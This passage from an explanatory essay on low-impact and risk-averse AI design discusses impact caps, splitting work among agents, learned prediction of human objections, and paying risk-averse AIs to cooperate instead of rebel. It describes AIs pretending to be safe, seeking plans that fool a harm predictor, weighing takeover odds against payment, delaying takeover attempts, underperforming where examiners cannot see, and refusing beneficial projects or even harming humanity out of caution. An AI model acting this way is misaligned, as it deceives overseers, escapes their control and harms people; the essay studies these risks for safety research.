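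The cap becomes worthwhile if people can learn from a small trial. If doctors treat 10 patients first and continue with the other 90 only if the treatment works, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 cures, nine more than if they treat all 100 at once. But if the harm takes ten years to appear, the doctors won't learn of it in time. A cap is also worthwhile if the harm grows faster than the benefit, as it would if a failed large plan could kill people who were never patients. And it is worthwhile if the agent's plan is more likely to be harmful than helpful, which can happen when a capable agent searches for whatever scores best on a flawed goal.

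All of this assumes that the measure registers the harm. One critic also pointed out that AUP aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects. An AI that was safe only because of AUP could still do lesser harm, so people couldn't safely use it to invent a better widget or advance somebody's career. They would have to save it for reducing risks to humanity's survival, where lesser harm might be acceptable. But Yudkowsky thinks reducing those risks requires a large intended effect, which a tight cap would forbid.

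Combining a looser cap on total change with a limit on side effects can permit a large intended effect without relying entirely on the measure to classify effects correctly. In the hospital example, adding a cap of 110 on total change would rule out plan C even when the measure misclassifies its damage, and would still allow plan B. But the designer has to know roughly how large the job should be, which is easier for treating 100 patients than for discovering a cure.

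### Can many small tasks replace a large one?

Designers might avoid the choice by dividing a large job among agents that each do something small. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead of a single agent with a goal. For example, one service could search for compounds that might treat cancer, another could predict which are poisonous and a third could design trials. Each would change very little by itself, and people would decide whether to combine the results.

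Side effects add up along with the benefits, though. Ten hospitals that each followed plan A would treat 100 patients in total, as many as plan B, but would cause 10 units of side effects instead of 5. Their advantage would be the chance to stop after the first hospital if something went wrong.

Whether a cap limits the total change depends on which actions and agents it covers. In Turner's 2018 design, the penalties for all of an agent's actions add up over a long period, such as 100 years. The agent can't avoid the limit by dividing its work into small steps, because every step uses part of the same budget. But a company that starts a new agent for each task also starts a new budget each time. If 1,000 agents may each cause 10 units of change, together they may cause 10,000. To limit the total, somebody has to count all the agents' changes against one budget.

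Even a shared account may not reveal what the pieces will do once people combine them. Half of the instructions for a weapon have almost no effect on their own, and the same is true for a laser that deflects an asteroid. Dividing the work therefore moves the decision about a large effect from the agent to the people who combine the pieces. That is an improvement if they understand the whole plan and have time to examine it. If they approve thousands of pieces a day without understanding how they fit together, the result may be as dangerous as a large plan from one agent.

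### Would predicting people's objections be enough?

If an AI could reliably tell which changes people would object to, designers could permit intended effects of any size. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*. Christiano proposed an agent that leaves something alone if it predicts that a person would call changing it problematic. Nobody would have to list the forbidden changes, because the agent would learn to predict people's judgments from examples. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many changes and could respond by being cautious.

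Christiano also argued that this agent should do at least as well as one that uses an impact measure. Suppose 1% of big changes are important, and the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important. It can then predict a 1% chance of importance for every big change. A reasonable learner should do no worse than this rule, so it gets the benefit of an impact measure and can improve as it learns more about what people care about. Christiano expected learning to work better than a handwritten definition, partly because learning had a better track record and partly because "low impact" seemed unlikely to have a clean definition.

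Yudkowsky first replied that people could not check enough of the changes. Suppose ten people can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the AI ranks its doubtful changes by risk and the catastrophic one is 1,000th, the AI will make that change unchecked if it is allowed to act at all. The 1% rule has the same problem. If a plan involves 100 big changes, each with an independent 1% chance of being important, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The agent then has to ask about nearly everything or accept a large risk.

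He also worried about how the learned concept would apply to new situations. A neural network can classify ordinary pictures well and still mistake certain patterns of static for a familiar object. Similarly, an AI that searches through many plans could find a harmful one that its predictor classifies as harmless. If designers understood the core of "low impact", they could work out how the concept applies to new plans instead of hoping that the examples had taught it correctly. Christiano recognized the danger in moving from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one whose plans might be partly designed to look low-impact.

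Christiano's comparison is convincing for average accuracy in familiar situations, because a learner that can use the size of a change should do at least as well as a measure of size alone. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the few plans that a strong optimizer would seek out, and good average accuracy guarantees little about those. The objection also applies to a handwritten measure unless that measure is correct, and the published ones have failed in simple cases. Christiano's approach also depends on people giving accurate answers about which effects matter.

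Developers now train agents to avoid actions that users would object to, which is closer to Christiano's proposal than to a general measure of impact. The results so far are uneven. GPT-6 Astra showed more restraint than its predecessor in one security test and less in another that seemed similar. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of unreliable generalization, although these results don't show that a measure of impact would have done better.

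### How tight should the limit be?

Designers who want some protection without giving up all large effects can choose a moderate limit. Armstrong argues in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to find the right one. For example, a designer can predict how a quantilizer will behave at the extreme values of q. But the best value is somewhere between them, and finding it requires knowing the true goal, which the designer couldn't write down.

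The trading example from the section on quantilizers shows how much the best setting can vary. The best setting there was q = 0.02, with an average net gain of $25,000 per trade. If crashes were twice as common, that setting would gain only about $100, and the best setting would be q = 0.32, with a gain of about $9,400. The profits would look almost the same in both cases, so a designer who saw only profits couldn't tell which setting was right.

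Armstrong mentions a similar parameter that makes an agent more or less pessimistic. Suppose a pessimistic AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The button might start a launch or cancel one, so either pressing it or leaving it alone could be disastrous. The AI can't decide which to do from a general level of caution.

Some designers would therefore start with a tight limit and loosen it as they gain experience. Turner, who suggested starting with the impact of one paperclip, argued in the 2018 post that this helps even if the agent is unaligned, because a tightly limited agent can do little damage whether or not it is pretending to be safe. Under this procedure, designers should stop loosening the limit as soon as the agent is useful. But nobody knows which new plans a looser limit will allow until they try it, and Turner accepted another researcher's objection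 that greedy people would be tempted to keep loosening it.

Barnett's list of ways in which an impact measure could help suggests when to loosen a limit. He distinguishes four uses, and only one of them requires a permanent limit on a finished agent:

| Use | When the limit applies | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Caution while the AI learns human values | Until the AI has strong evidence of what people want | The AI judging that evidence correctly |
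| Safety during training and testing | Until the tests are over | The finished AI being safe without the limit |
| Restricting an AI built for particular tasks | Permanently | Useful tasks that fit within the limit |
| Clearer thinking about AI safety | Never | Researchers finding better concepts |

To illustrate the first use, Barnett imagines an AI that does the laundry and the dishes while it learns about human culture and philosophy. It takes on larger tasks as it gathers evidence, and might eventually run a company. Barnett doesn't expect this to happen, because he isn't optimistic that an AI can learn human values so completely. During testing, a limit would protect people if a model turned out to have dangerous goals before its developers had finished training it. The objection that low-impact agents can't do enough is weak in these two cases, because the developer eventually removes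 the limit.

Designers who raise an agent's limit because it has behaved well assume that it will behave similarly when the stakes are higher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that one relevant trait, the *risk premium*, changes with the stakes in some models. The risk premium is the share of expected money a model will give up to avoid a gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, were close to risk-neutral at every scale. It is reassuring that the frontier models became more cautious, but a test with small sums would have given the wrong figure for large ones.

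### Making AIs averse to risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs so that extra resources matter less to them the more they have. This proposal restricts neither total change nor side effects. An AI trained this way would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a likely payment to a smaller chance of seizing the world.

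The proposal gives the AI a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Take α = 0.01, and suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth

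0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)).

This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage. A risk-neutral AI that cared about resources would want more than half the universe. Even with α = 0.000001, which makes the AI nearly risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, the necessary payment is only about $3.94 million.

The size of the AI's work doesn't affect this calculation, so a risk-averse AI could still help cure a disease. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with personal savings but takes larger risks for the fund because of how it pays bonuses. Paying an AI could also persuade it to reveal bad goals or do safety research.

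But the protection fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. No payment is then large enough, because the AI's utility has a ceiling. The proposal is therefore meant mainly for AIs that might fail to take over. Critics object that it could just delay an attempt until the AI is more likely to succeed. In a reply to readers, Forethought argues that a paid confession could warn people as well as a failed rebellion would, without the damage. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubts this, because people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a laboratory. The commenter also expects that developers might not want to use a model that openly admits to bad goals, and would keep retraining it until it stopped accepting deals.

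Another problem with paying an AI for work is that people can reward only what they can judge. An AI that works only for payment has no reason to improve its safety research in ways its examiners can't detect. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until people can evaluate the work, or examining randomly chosen parts of it in depth.

Risk aversion can also interfere with large intended effects. A risk-averse AI that cares about human welfare might refuse to carry out a project that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future, even if people consider the risk well worth taking. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse futures. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare. They say it fits better with an AI that follows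 instructions within fixed rules.

Nobody knows whether training can produce the required attitude at the highest stakes. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles of up to $100,000, but world domination is a much larger prize. Current models are also much less risk-averse than the target. With α = 0.000001, an AI would value an even chance of $10 million or nothing at about $693,000. That is 86% below the average payout of $5 million, a gap called the risk premium. The frontier models in the benchmark had risk premiums of roughly 15% to 24% at that scale.

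*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's general character can make it risk-averse in situations unlike those in its training. The experiments used models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the amount of training text affected the result by far the most. The experiments did not settle whether the models' preferences were consistent enough for people to buy their cooperation. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were better for the less capable AIs that would come before them.
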